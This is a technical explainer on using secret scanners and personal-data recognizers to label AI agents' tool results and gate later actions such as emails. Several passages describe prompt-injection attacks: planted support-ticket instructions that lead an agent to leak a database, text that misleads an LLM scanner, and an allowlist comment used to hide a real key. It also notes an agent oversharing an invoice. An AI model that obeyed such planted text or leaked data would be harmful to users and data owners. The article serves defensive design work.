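# Secret and personal-data detectors as sources of "contains sensitive data" labels for AI agents

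## Why would an agent's tool results be scanned for sensitive data?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, which are programs that open a file, search a mailbox, query a database or send a message. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as AI models acting on computer systems for a human user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. On each turn, the model calls a tool and reads the data it returns, known as the tool result, before choosing its next call. The time-ordered record of calls and results is the trace, and software that supervises an agent from outside generally has little other information to use.

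Tool results often contain data that should not be passed on, including secrets and personal data. Secrets are credentials that grant access, such as passwords, private keys, and API keys (strings that programs send to an online service to prove who is calling). Personal data is information that identifies or describes a particular person, and many sources call it personally identifiable information (PII). A detector is any program that searches content for such data. Secret detectors are usually called scanners, and personal-data detectors are usually called recognizers.

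### The support ticket and the email

Suppose an employee at a software company asks an AI assistant to look into an open support ticket and then email an outside contractor about the fault. The assistant calls the ticket tool, reads the result, and looks up a page or two of documentation. Several steps later, it calls the email tool with the contractor's address. The ticket might contain only three harmless lines about an export button, or it might include the customer's name, phone number and home address, or an API key the customer pasted in to show their setup.

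That data can leak by accident, if the assistant quotes too much of the ticket, or because someone planted instructions in the text it reads. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison describes a similar case, demonstrated by the firm General Analysis. A developer asks a coding assistant for the latest support tickets, one of which contains an attacker's instructions. The assistant has access to the whole database and may follow them. The database company Supabase also describes the demonstration in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). In its account, the private data ends up in a text field that the attacker can see. Christodorescu and colleagues collect eleven attacks on agent products, several of which end with an outsider obtaining credentials or personal data.

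An obvious safety rule is that an agent should not send anything to outsiders after reading sensitive data. Invariant Labs, which makes rule-checking software for agents, publishes nearly the same rule. Its software raises an error if a tool result contains personal data and the agent later calls the email tool with an address outside the company. A sensitivity label is a recorded statement that a tool result contains sensitive data, and a gate is a check that allows, blocks or holds an action according to the labels set so far.

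An earlier form of the rule needs no detector. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a policy that forbids a program to send any message after it has read any file. The monitor for this policy starts in a "no file read" state, moves to "file read" the first time the program reads a file, and from then on halts the program if it tries to send. The monitor only has to check the type of each operation. Schneider's definition requires that each test that moves the monitor between states be one that a computer can always answer yes or no from the current step. Testing whether the program read a file meets that condition, but testing whether it read something sensitive does not until somebody supplies a procedure that takes the contents and returns an answer.

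Customers write tickets all day, and labeling each one with a detector takes less work than labeling it by hand. The rules in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) can include a test of this kind, which checks whether a tool's result matches a given pattern. The system can evaluate the test only after the tool has returned. In the support example, the assistant therefore requests the ticket, the detector scans the returned text and decides whether to set a label, and only then can the gate judge the email.

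If the company went back to Schneider's version and treated every ticket as sensitive, it wouldn't need to check the contents, but its support assistant could never write to a contractor about a ticket. Invariant Labs publishes a similar rule, under which sending an external email after any look at the inbox raises an error, whatever the inbox contained. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often coarse rules flag harmless runs. The paper replays recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under attack, against five general rules, each of which requires approval before a risky kind of action, such as a payment or an external message. The recordings contained no approvals, so in effect the rules flagged every action of a risky kind. They flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless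 runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, where the agent's job is to make payments, they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs. The support assistant's trace is missing different information, since it doesn't record whether the ticket was sensitive, but the effect on a rule about past events is much the same.

Another shortcut is to scan the outgoing email instead of the ticket. This catches an assistant that copies the API key into its message unchanged, and it would probably block fewer harmless emails. But language models rewrite what they read, so an assistant can convey a customer's situation without using one phrase from the ticket. In one of the attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, the data left in encoded form. A label set when the data arrives does not depend on the form in which the data leaves.

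The label applies even when the email has nothing to do with the sensitive part of the ticket. This drawback is partly unavoidable. Schneider points out that a monitor watching a single run cannot enforce a ban on information flow exactly, because whether information flowed depends partly on what would have happened in other runs. The monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, which also forbids some runs in which nothing leaked.

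### Where detectors come from

Companies built sensitive-data detectors for purposes other than scanning agents' tool results. One was data-loss prevention (DLP), which inspects content to stop sensitive data from leaving an organisation. Vontu (2004), an early vendor, announced a product that monitored outgoing email, web posts and file transfers for customer data and reported incidents for follow-up. Vontu also promised to end "the false positives problem". According to *Understanding and Selecting a DLP Solution* (2007), a guide by the analyst firm Securosis, DLP began as a passive monitor on the company network. Nearly every buyer eventually wanted to block traffic as well. Blocking was easiest for email, which can be delayed while the software checks it.

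The monitor's findings went to people for review. Rich (2007), in a later part of *Understanding And Selecting A DLP Solution*, calls the queue in which staff work through incidents the most important component of the user interface. Rich (2012), in *The Securosis Guide to RSA 2012*, describes the handler's job as determining whether the incident is real, how severe it is and what to do about it. Rich estimates that this takes about one full-time person for every 10,000 monitored employees, though known cases range from one per 25,000 to one per 1,000. Rich also advises running even minor policy changes in a monitoring mode before they block anything.

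Secret scanning started with code. Developers write credentials into their programs for convenience, and the credentials then leak along with the code. *Guide to secret scanning* (Robertson and Kosinski, 2026) explains that scanners search code repositories, including old versions, and now also workplace tools such as Jira and Slack. The code-hosting company GitHub first searched public code for its own access tokens, then extended the search to credentials from cloud providers (GitHub, 2018). It sent each possible credential to the relevant provider, which could check that it was genuine and decide whether to revoke it. The provider typically contacted the owner either way.

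GitHub also added blocking later, in April 2022, when it began a trial of "push protection", which stops a developer from uploading code that contains a secret. According to GitHub's *Push protection is generally available, and free for all public repositories* (2023), the feature blocks only types of secret with low false-positive rates, and a developer can override a block by giving a reason. GitHub made push protection the default for all uploads to public repositories in February 2024, as its *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) reports.

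In August 2025, GitHub (2025) extended this scanning to agents. For public repositories, it scans the inputs of tool calls that agents make through its server and, by default, blocks a call if it detects a secret, again with a link to proceed anyway. GitHub warned that this would not stop leaks of other kinds of data. GitHub (2026) has also made the scanner generally available as a tool that coding agents can run before they commit code.

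In most of this history, a finding has consequences only after it reaches a person, such as an incident handler, someone on a cloud provider's staff, or a developer who knows that the key is a dummy. A gate on an agent's actions can act on a finding without involving anyone. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, has a component called *PIIMiddleware* that can check tool results for personal data, though this setting is off by default. If the developer has chosen the blocking option, it raises an error as soon as it detects a match. The support assistant may be running at night, when nobody is there to click an override link.

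This matters most for false alarms. An API key that the detector missed went unseen by a DLP handler, just as it does by a gate. But a harmless message in the incident queue took the handler a few minutes at most, while a harmless ticket labeled as sensitive means the contractor never gets the email. Similarly, Kekatos and colleagues consider a 29.3% firing rate on harmless runs good enough for sorting cases for human review, but not for a gate.

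### Counting the errors

Suppose the company runs its detector over 1,000 tickets, 50 of which actually contain a secret or personal data. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Detector flags the ticket | Detector stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket contains sensitive data | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ticket is harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of sensitive items that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are sensitive, here 40 of 78, or about 51%. The base rate is the share of all items that are sensitive, here 5%.

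It is easy to mistake the false-positive rate for the complement of precision. A 4% false-positive rate sounds excellent, yet nearly half the labels that this detector sets are wrong, simply because there are so many more harmless tickets to be wrong about. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b, the relation is

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

With the same detector (r = 0.8, f = 0.04), precision drops to about 17% in a mailbox where only 1% of messages are sensitive, and rises to 83% in a customer database where 20% of rows are sensitive. A precision figure therefore applies only to the collection it was measured on, and an agent that moves between tickets, code and documentation encounters a different base rate in each.

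A detector's accuracy also depends on whether it is measured per span or per ticket. Many detectors report spans, the individual stretches of text that they mark as findings. One correct span is enough to label a ticket, so a detector that misses half of all phone numbers can still correctly label most tickets that contain ten of them. If a ticket's only sensitive content is one API key, a detector that misses the key leaves the ticket unlabeled.

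### What a finding leaves open

The word "sensitive" in the rule combines three questions: whether the text matches a sensitive type, such as a phone number or a known key format; whether it is confidential in this context; and whether this particular recipient may have it. A detector checks only whether the text matches a type, and it sometimes gets that wrong. Rich mentions a very large DLP user whose policy for account numbers raised an unacceptable number of false alarms because the numbers looked too much like others in everyday correspondence.

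A detector can correctly match data that nobody needs to protect. LangChain's built-in types include any email address and any URL, so a developer who switches on the URL type gets a finding for every ticket with a link to the public help pages. GitHub's *What is push protection?* lists "It's used in tests" separately from "It's a false positive" among the reasons a developer can give for overriding a block, since a string can have the format of a real credential and protect nothing. If 10 of the 40 correctly flagged tickets in the table held only business contact details that the customers publish on their own websites, those 10 findings would still be correct about the type of data, but only 30 of the detector's 78 findings, or 38%, would concern anything confidential.

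Detecting sensitive data in a file doesn't show whether a particular recipient may have it. In a test case from *SafeHarness* (2026), a user asks an agent to share a customer list containing names, email addresses and phone numbers with an outside marketing agency. A planted instruction tells the agent to email a second outside address. The system blocks that email but lets the sharing with the agency go through, and the evaluation counts the outcome as safe. A recognizer run over the file would return the same findings for both recipients, because the file is the same.

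In an example from *AgentRaft* (2026), a user wants to email someone the total cost of an order, but the agent attaches the full invoice, including personal details. The user chose the recipient, so the fault is that the agent sent more than the task required.

Judging such cases takes information that a detector doesn't have. The guard model in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026) receives the conversation history and must decide whether sharing is proper given the relationship between the parties. A detector that scans a ticket has only the ticket's text, and the assistant may not choose a recipient until several steps later. The customer also counts as an outsider, so if the assistant writes back to confirm the phone number on the ticket, a gate that applies the rule literally will block the email. The detector's finding is correct, but the customer supplied the number.

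## How do scanners recognize a secret?

A support ticket might contain an access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the password Bluebird7, and the 40-character ID of a change to the company's code. The key and the password are secrets. The change ID is harmless, although it looks more like a secret than the password does. A typical scanner runs a series of tests on the text that take little compute. Some scanners then try a suspected key on the service that issued it, and newer ones use a language model to judge from context whether a suspected secret is real.

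### Fixed formats and checksums

Keys with a fixed format are the easiest to find. A regular expression, or regex, is a compact description of a set of strings. The regex for AWS access key IDs is `AKIA[A-Z0-9]{16}`, which matches the letters AKIA followed by 16 characters, each a capital letter or a digit. Few other strings match, because a random run of capitals and digits starts with AKIA only about once in 1.7 million cases (36⁴).

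Writing such a rule still involves choices. For example, according to the security company Praetorian, requiring a word boundary at the start or end of a match rules out some chance matches but may also miss real keys. The AWS rule for the open-source scanner Gitleaks, as printed by Reed (2026) in *OSS Spotlight*, accepts several prefixes besides AKIA, including AIDA and AROA, which AWS puts in front of user and role IDs. These IDs grant no access, so an agent that reads a page of AWS account settings could trigger the rule without seeing a key. Even an AKIA string is only half a credential, since it works together with a 40-character secret key that has no prefix.

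The larger limit is that a rule finds only secrets in the format it describes. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023) ran nine scanners on 818 code repositories and examined samples of what each one missed. They found that TruffleHog, another open-source scanner, had no rules for the keys of two services, and that the rules of a scanner called Whispers had not changed since August 2021. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports that GitHub's push protection does not recognize the format of 51.8% of the credentials in public GitHub code that still worked in July 2026. That figure probably overstates the gap in coverage somewhat, since owners and providers are more likely to have revoked the credentials that GitHub did recognize.

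Some issuers have changed their keys to make them easier to find. GitHub says many of its old access tokens were 40 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f), the same format as the hashes that identify code changes. Its newer tokens begin with a short prefix such as `ghp_`. GitHub expected the prefix alone to reduce its false-positive rate to 0.5%, but did not say whether this meant 0.5% of findings or 0.5% of harmless strings.

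The new tokens also end in a checksum, a value calculated from the characters before it. To test one type of token, the scanner library *keyhog-scanner 0.5.39* removes `ghp_` and checks that 36 letters and digits remain. It then calculates the checksum of the first 30 characters with a standard formula called CRC32 and compares the result with the last six. A random string passes about once in 57 billion cases (62⁶). According to GitHub's *Announcing npm’s new access token format*, tokens for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, have the same kind of prefix and checksum.

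A checksum test can be run without a network connection and without revealing the token to anyone, which makes it attractive for scanning tool results. But passing the test doesn't show that the token works. CRC32 is a public algorithm, so anyone can make up a token that passes, and revoked tokens still pass.

### Keywords and generic patterns

Many services issue keys with no prefix. A key for the fitness service Strava, for example, is 40 lower-case letters and digits, so the rule that Basak and colleagues describe also requires the word "strava" within 40 characters of the match. Gitleaks also uses keywords to save time, by searching for a rule's keywords first and skipping the slower regex if it finds none.

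A nearby keyword is weak evidence that a string is a secret. A code-change ID also has 40 lower-case letters and digits, so a message giving the ID of a change to the company's Strava integration could satisfy the rule. Basak and colleagues found that TruffleHog's rule for GitLab, a code-hosting service, accepted 20 to 22 letters, digits or certain symbols near the word "gitlab". It reported "add-a-file-using-the-", part of the address of a GitLab help page, as a token.

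Passwords have no fixed format, so scanners look for the words that people write around them, as in `password = ...`. These generic patterns also match a lot of ordinary text. The false matches in Basak and colleagues' study include "testpassword", "sampletoken" and `pwd`, a command that prints the current folder. A rule for private keys matched a template that contained only the opening line of a key. Generic patterns also miss secrets when the wording differs from what the scanner's developers expected. The scanner Whispers looked for names ending in "key" or "token", so it missed secrets where the word came earlier or didn't appear at all. A pattern that looks for the word "password" would miss the one in a customer's message such as "you can log in as me with Bluebird7".

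Keywords work better as a first filter than as the final test of whether something is a secret. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. Its keyword list covers key prefixes, the opening words of database addresses, the header lines of private keys, and generic names such as SECRET and TOKEN. A match only selects a skill for closer analysis, which uses one method for the written instructions and another for the code.

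### Entropy

Random keys tend to use many different characters about equally often, whereas ordinary text repeats some characters and rarely uses others. Shannon entropy measures this. If each distinct character makes up a share p of a string, the entropy in bits per character is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A string that repeats one character has an entropy of 0. For a string of n characters in which a given character occurs c times, p = c/n, and the formula becomes

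H = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ c log₂ c.

To show how entropy can mislead a scanner, Basak and colleagues compare the random-looking key 2b95710rD1e6287e69Z8f2E24373449d879b70c7601B3x9 with the dummy string "ThisIsAReallyLongString". They report an entropy of 4.08 bits for the key and 4.11 for the dummy string, which would make the dummy string look more random. But calculating the entropies directly gives the key the higher value.

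| | Random-looking key | ThisIsAReallyLongString |
|---|---|---|
| Characters (n) | 47 | 23 |
| Distinct characters | 21 | 18 |
| log₂ n | 5.55 | 4.52 |
| Σ c log₂ c | 67.65 | 10.00 |
| Entropy, recalculated | 4.12 | 4.09 |
| Entropy, as printed | 4.08 | 4.11 |

The printed figures appear to be the correct values, cut off after two decimals and swapped. The paper's broader point still holds, because a gap of 0.03 bits is too small to be useful in practice. A threshold of 4 flags both strings, and a threshold of 4.5 flags neither. The key scores low for its length because 34 of its 47 characters are digits, which repeat often. The formula also doesn't account for character order, so the alphabet written from a to z scores 4.70 bits and exceeds the higher threshold.

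The second version of the formula shows that short strings can't score highly. Every count c is at least 1, so the sum is never negative, and H cannot exceed log₂ n. This maximum is 4.46 bits for 22 characters and 4.52 for 23, so a threshold of 4.5 can never flag a string shorter than 23 characters. An AWS key ID has 20 characters and cannot score above 4.32. Bluebird7 has nine characters, all different, and scores only 3.17. Even a threshold of 3.5 would miss every password of 11 characters or fewer.

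Hexadecimal strings use only 16 characters, so they cannot exceed 4 bits of entropy per character, whatever their length. A scanner meant to catch hexadecimal keys therefore needs a separate, lower threshold, which code-change IDs pass as easily as keys do. The ID that Basak and colleagues give as an example of a false alarm scores 3.82. Such strings are very common in code. *SecretBench* (2023), the labeled collection behind their study, contains 97,479 candidate secrets. About two-thirds fall into a category of random strings and harmless IDs, and fewer than 1% of those are real secrets.

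GitHub gives an entropy of 178 bits for its newer tokens. The figure is compatible with these limits because it describes how many different tokens the generator could have produced. A scanner examines a single token, so it can measure only how evenly that token uses its characters.

Entropy is more useful as a second test on strings that a pattern has already matched. Reed explains that a Gitleaks rule can combine a regex with an entropy threshold. In one of Basak and colleagues' examples, a rule for the payment company Stripe matches `sk_live_` followed by a row of ones. The ones have an entropy of 0, so even a very low threshold would filter out this dummy key.

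### Allowlists and encoded text

An allowlist makes a scanner ignore false alarms that would otherwise recur every day. For example, AWS's documentation uses the key AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE, which matches the format of a real key but grants no access. According to Reed, a Gitleaks allowlist can exempt particular code changes, file paths or words, and a developer can exempt a single line with the comment `gitleaks:allow`.

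These exceptions are safe only if the people who write the text want the scanner to catch real secrets. A developer who marks a dummy key in the company's own code usually does. But anyone who can write in a support ticket can put `gitleaks:allow` next to a real key, and the scanner would skip it. A company that runs Gitleaks on tool results should turn this exception off.

Scanners can also miss secrets by skipping whole file types. Basak and colleagues report that ggshield, a scanner from the company GitGuardian, skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms, although HTML was among the five file types with the most secrets in their benchmark. An agent that fetches web pages may receive a lot of HTML. According to GitHub's *What is an Application Card?*, its AI-based detection skips findings under certain conditions, including when the path contains "test", "mock" or "spec".

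Encoded text gets past all of these tests unless the scanner decodes it first. In Base64, a common way of writing arbitrary data in 64 printable characters, AWS's example key begins with QUtJQUlP, which no rule for AKIA will match. Scanners such as TruffleHog therefore decode stretches that could be encoded text and run their rules on the result. Decoding matters for ordinary files as well as for attacks, because Kubernetes, a widely used system for running server software, routinely represents passwords in Base64 in its configuration files. A key encoded twice needs a second round of decoding, and a scanner cannot decode a scheme that its developers did not include.

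### Live verification

All of these tests check how a string looks. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites GitGuardian's count of almost 24 million secrets in public code changes from 2024 and notes that detecting a credential does not establish that it was live. In *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets*, Leon recalls that scanners in 2019 relied on entropy and a few regexes, and that security teams wanted a tool that reported only working credentials.

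Live verification means trying the credential to see if it works. For an AWS key, TruffleHog calls GetCallerIdentity, a function that returns the identity behind the credentials if AWS accepts them. GitHub also tests secrets with their issuers. According to GitHub's *Validity checks*, it typically uses requests that only read data, and it chooses functions that return no personal information. Verification removes most false alarms. In Basak and colleagues' test, it raised TruffleHog's precision from 6% to 90% but cut its findings from about 91,000 to 611.

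A successful check is good evidence that the issuer accepted the credential at that moment. It does not show what the credential gives access to, although GitHub can retrieve details such as the owner for some types. A working key may also protect nothing, because security teams plant decoy keys that alert them when somebody tries to use one. Basak and colleagues found false positives among TruffleHog's verified results, including dummy web addresses containing a password.

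A failed check is weak evidence that the string is harmless. The password Bluebird7, for example, may open the customer's account on an internal system that the scanner can't reach or doesn't know about. GitHub's *About evaluating alerts* separates "inactive" secrets from "unknown" ones, which it describes as possibly active. A secret is "unknown" if GitHub has no check for its type or if the check did not succeed. Basak and colleagues observed that TruffleHog did not report an active secret when the issuer's server was unreachable. If a company set sensitivity labels only for verified secrets, its gate would ignore nearly all internal passwords, and a network failure could leave other secrets unlabeled too.

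Checking a possible secret also discloses it to whoever runs the server that receives it. If the string is a Strava key, Strava learns little from receiving it. But the keyword rule might have matched another company's key that appeared near the word "strava", and the scanner would then send a working credential to the wrong company. For a web address that contains a user name and password, the scanner contacts the server named in the address, which an attacker may have written. A scanner used to enforce a rule against sending secrets to outsiders could therefore break that rule itself, so it should at least be limited in which strings it may send and where.

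### Learned filters and language models

Much of the information that formats and entropy scores miss is in the surrounding text. A person who reads "the new portal password is Bluebird7" can tell from the wording that Bluebird7 is a password. *Argus* (2025), which proposes a detection system of several cooperating AI agents, notes that regex and entropy tools cannot recognize a readable placeholder or tell whether other files in a project refer to a given string.

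A scanner can use regexes to extract candidates and a language model to classify each one as a secret or not. Rahman and Wahab (2025) trained models to do this in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*. Their best model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.985. A company could run a model of this size on its own machines instead of sending the text elsewhere. But the model classifies only what the regexes extract, so it can't catch a password they miss.

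*Finding leaked passwords with AI* describes how GitHub uses a language model to search for passwords directly. The system became generally available in October 2024. The prompt contained a description of the problem, the file and its location, and a strict format for the answer. The first version, built on GPT-3.5-Turbo, did reasonably well on GitHub's own test cases but failed badly in some customers' repositories, which contained unusual file types. Asking the model the same question several times made its answers more consistent but no more precise. Having the larger GPT-4 confirm each candidate improved precision without reducing recall, but took more computing power. Because a language model can invent strings, the system also checks that each reported password occurs in the input.

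GitHub has since changed what the confirming model reads. According to *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, published in June 2026, a short snippet often gives too little context, while a whole file adds noise and cost. The system therefore gives the model information about how the program uses the value, such as whether it later passes the value to a database or puts it in a login request. This removed about 76% of a set of false alarms that customers had confirmed. GitHub says detection remained strong but doesn't report how many real secrets the new step discarded, which is at least as important for a gate as the reduction in false alarms.

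Speed matters too if a scanner has to read every tool result before the agent can continue. Ozturkler and Fu (2026), in *GitHub’s model for secret detection*, present a specialized classifier that cut the median scan time by 86%. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code*, reports that it is based on ModernBERT, a compact model suited to classifying text rather than writing it. According to GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026), push protection now uses AI-based detection as well, so a model can stop an upload as well as raise an alert. GitHub still uses the older method where it suffices. When GitHub (2026) began scanning the logs of automated builds and tests in November, it searched them for providers' known formats.

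Most of these systems were built for code, where a filter can follow a value from one line to the next, which it can't do in a support ticket. Microsoft's Secret Finder is designed for material closer to what an agent reads. *Introducing Secret Finder* (Chen, 2026) describes it as a tool for emails, chat logs, documents and screenshots, with separate stages for detecting a candidate, verifying it and analyzing its context. Some personal-data recognizers also cover secrets. For example, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) includes a test on credentials in code.

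Language models still miss secrets. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) describes a reference set of 194 credentials from the JavaScript code of 113 companies' web applications. An Opus model, given the code and a strict definition of a secret, found 167 of them (86%), and a human analyst added the other 27. The model's true recall may be lower, because the set leaves out any credential that both the model and the analyst missed.

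Attackers can also mislead a language model that scans tool results, which they can't do to a regex, because the model reads the same text as the agent, including anything an attacker has put there. If the ticket contains a line claiming that all keys below are expired test data, the model might not flag a working key, but the AKIA rule would still match it.

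## How do recognizers find personal data?

Many secrets are machine-made strings, so a scanner can often recognize one by its format alone. That also works for some personal data, such as card numbers, but names, street addresses and birth dates look like ordinary text. Recognizers therefore depend more on the words around a possible finding. Three designs are common, and the same support ticket, invented for illustration, shows where they differ:

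> This is Dana Whitfield. Export of document 512448830 keeps failing for order 4000002026110781. I have chemotherapy on Tuesdays, so please phone 212-555-0143 or write to dana.whitfield@example.com. I already tried help@example.org. My portal password is Bluebird7.

Dana's name, phone number, email address, password and treatment are sensitive. The document number, the order number and the help desk's address are not.

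### Patterns and context words

Presidio, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, combines hand-written patterns with a trained model. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, the toolkit runs a set of recognizers over the text, each of which looks for one or more types of data. Each finding gives the type of data, where it starts and ends in the text, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Thoughtworks (2025), a technology consultancy, has used Presidio alongside language models in companies with strict rules on data sharing, but warns that Presidio can miss or misidentify data.

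Patterns can't find names, so Presidio uses named-entity recognition for those, in which a trained model marks the names of people, places and similar things. The default model comes from spaCy, an open-source library for language processing, and would very likely mark "Dana Whitfield" as a person.

Recognizers find numbers by matching patterns. The source code in Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference* has five patterns for US Social Security numbers. A number in the usual written form, with separators between its three groups of digits, scores 0.5. Nine digits in a row score only 0.05, because many other numbers look like that. These scores are a developer's rating of how strongly a pattern suggests the type, not measured probabilities. The recognizer also discards numbers that cannot be genuine, such as those starting with 000 or 666, and a few well-known samples such as 123456789.

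Dana's document number, 512448830, has nine digits, so it scores 0.05 as a Social Security number and 0.05 as a US passport number. If one of a type's context words appears near a match, Presidio adds 0.35 to the score, then raises the result to 0.4 if it is lower than that. In Microsoft's *Example 6*, a five-digit match for a US zip code goes from 0.01 to 0.4 because the word "zip" is nearby. The context words for passports include "travel" and "document", so the word "document" in Dana's ticket raises the number's passport score to 0.4. Presidio's default mechanism compares single words, so a developer who wanted to require the phrase "travel document" would have to write a replacement.

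With each request, a program can also pass Presidio context words that aren't in the text itself, such as the name of a database column. This is useful for an agent's tool results, since a database row may contain only the value 90210, with "zip" appearing just once, as the column name.

### The Luhn test

For some types, Presidio also checks whether the digits are consistent with each other. For card numbers, which end in a check digit, it uses the Luhn test. Starting from the second-to-last digit and moving left, the test doubles every other digit and replaces any two-digit result with the sum of its digits. The number passes if these results and the unchanged digits add up to a multiple of 10.

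Dana's order number passes the Luhn check. Its unchanged digits add up to 15. The others, read from the right, are 8, 0, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 4. Doubling them, and subtracting 9 from any result above 9, gives 7, 0, 2, 4, 4, 0, 0 and 8, which add up to 25. The total is 40, a multiple of 10, as the check requires.

Passing the Luhn test is weak evidence that a number belongs to a card. For any first 15 digits, exactly one last digit makes the Luhn sum a multiple of 10, so a random 16-digit string passes one time in ten. If a tool returns a spreadsheet with 20 unrelated 16-digit order numbers, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The test works well for its intended use, catching typing mistakes in numbers already known to be card numbers.

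Presidio nevertheless gives any match that passes its checksum the maximum score of 1.0, regardless of the pattern's own score or the surrounding words. A match that fails gets 0, and Presidio drops it. The next order number, 4000002026110782, has a checksum total of 41 and fails, so whether Presidio reports a customer's card number depends on the last digit of the order number. By default, Presidio would still report the failing number as a US bank account, because that type covers numbers of 8 to 17 digits and has no checksum, according to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*.

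Microsoft's own data-loss prevention software assigns only low confidence to a pattern match that passes the checksum, according to Microsoft's *Credit card number*. High confidence also requires a card-related keyword or an expiry date within 300 characters. Dana's ticket mentions neither a card nor an expiry date, so the software would assign the order number low confidence, while Presidio gives it a perfect score.

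### Confidence scores and thresholds

Presidio discards any finding that scores below a threshold set by the developer. Each setting gives the detector a different balance of precision and recall, known as an operating point. The default threshold is 0, which keeps every match, however weak. The Presidio component that deepset offers for its Haystack framework uses 0.35. Equalify, a tool that processes university course materials, uses 0.85. It also turns off detection of names, dates and places, because Presidio often mistook technical terms, company names and job titles for them.

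These thresholds treat the scores in Dana's ticket as follows:

| Text | Reported as | Score | Kept at 0 | Kept at 0.35 | Kept at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both email addresses | Email address | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4000002026110781 | Card number | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 512448830 | Passport number | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 512448830 | Social Security number | 0.05 | Yes | No | No |

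A higher threshold removes both false alarms about the document number, but any threshold high enough to remove the one about the order number would also remove every other finding. A high threshold can also discard real data. A genuine Social Security number in its usual written form scores 0.5, or 0.85 if a word such as "ssn" is nearby. At a threshold of 0.85, Presidio would discard the number if the customer wrote it without such a word, but would still report Dana's order number as a credit card.

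Presidio reports nothing for the password Bluebird7 at any threshold, because its built-in types don't include passwords. A company that relied on Presidio would also need a secret scanner.

### Extractors that take the wanted types as input

Models in the GLiNER family take the text and a list of types to look for. The original GLiNER model scores every short stretch of text for each requested type and reports the combinations that exceed a threshold. The developer writes no patterns and can change the list for each request.

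NVIDIA's *GLiNER-PII Model Overview* (2025) gives an example much like Dana's ticket, in which a customer who can't log in provides a username, a phone number and an email address. The program requests those three types, and NVIDIA's model returns the three spans, each with a score of 0.99. If the program had requested only email addresses, the model would not have reported the phone number.

For Dana's ticket, a company could ask the model to find names, email addresses, phone numbers and passwords. The model might then find Bluebird7 from the words "my portal password is", which Presidio can't do. It also shouldn't report the order number as a card number, because card numbers aren't on the list. If the company added them, the model would have to tell from the context that 4000002026110781 isn't one. Each added type makes the search more complete but also adds a way for the model to be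 wrong.

*GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) trains a small model of this kind on 42 types. Some of the model's distinctions would be useful for labeling tool results. For example, it separates sensitive dates from the dates of documents and transactions, so a company could ignore the date on an invoice. Findings can overlap. The model may mark a web address as sensitive and separately mark an access token inside it, and a full name may contain a first name and a last name.

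A program can also give the model a short description of each type, so the company could try asking for customers' private email addresses rather than all email addresses. It is unclear how well the model would follow such a description, because Zaratiana and colleagues tested it only on seven common types, such as names and phone numbers. Even on these types, it tended to report too many names, sometimes mistaking common nouns or the names of organisations and products for people's names. One remedy Zaratiana and colleagues suggest is a separate threshold for each type.

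A threshold that works for Presidio won't necessarily work for these models. A Presidio score of 0.5 may be a rating that a developer gave to a pattern in advance, whereas a trained GLiNER model computes its score from the text of the particular ticket. Thresholds also vary for a single model. NVIDIA uses 0.5 in its example but evaluated the model at 0.3.

### Classifiers with fixed categories

OpenAI Privacy Filter, released in 2026, is a token classifier. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a class to each one. The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* lists eight categories. Six cover private persons' names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates. The other two are account numbers and secrets, so Bluebird7 falls within the filter's scope without a separate request.

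To show where a finding starts and ends, the model splits each of its eight categories into four classes, for tokens that begin a finding, lie inside it, end it, or form the whole finding. One more class covers background text, for a total of 8 × 4 + 1 = 33. If each word in Dana's ticket is one token, the model should label "Dana" as the beginning of a private person's name and "Whitfield" as the end.

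OpenAI built the classifier from a model that it had first trained to generate text. Such a model uses only the text before each token, so OpenAI changed it to use the text on both sides. Each of its eight layers relates a token to the 128 tokens before it and the 128 after it, a window of 257 including the token itself. Information can therefore travel at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens in either direction. The model can process 128,000 tokens at once, but text more than 1,024 tokens away from a token can't affect how the model classifies it.

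This limit matters because the model relies heavily on nearby clues. In OpenAI's tests, it found 92% of phone numbers when the preceding words introduced one, but only 32% when the number stood alone. OpenAI also tested texts that introduced a code word, such as "marigold" for an account number, and gave the number much later. Recall fell as the distance between the two grew. An agent's tool results can have the same structure, such as when a long table names its columns only in the first line. The model can't connect a phone number 3,000 tokens further down to its heading unless a program repeats the heading beside each value before scanning.

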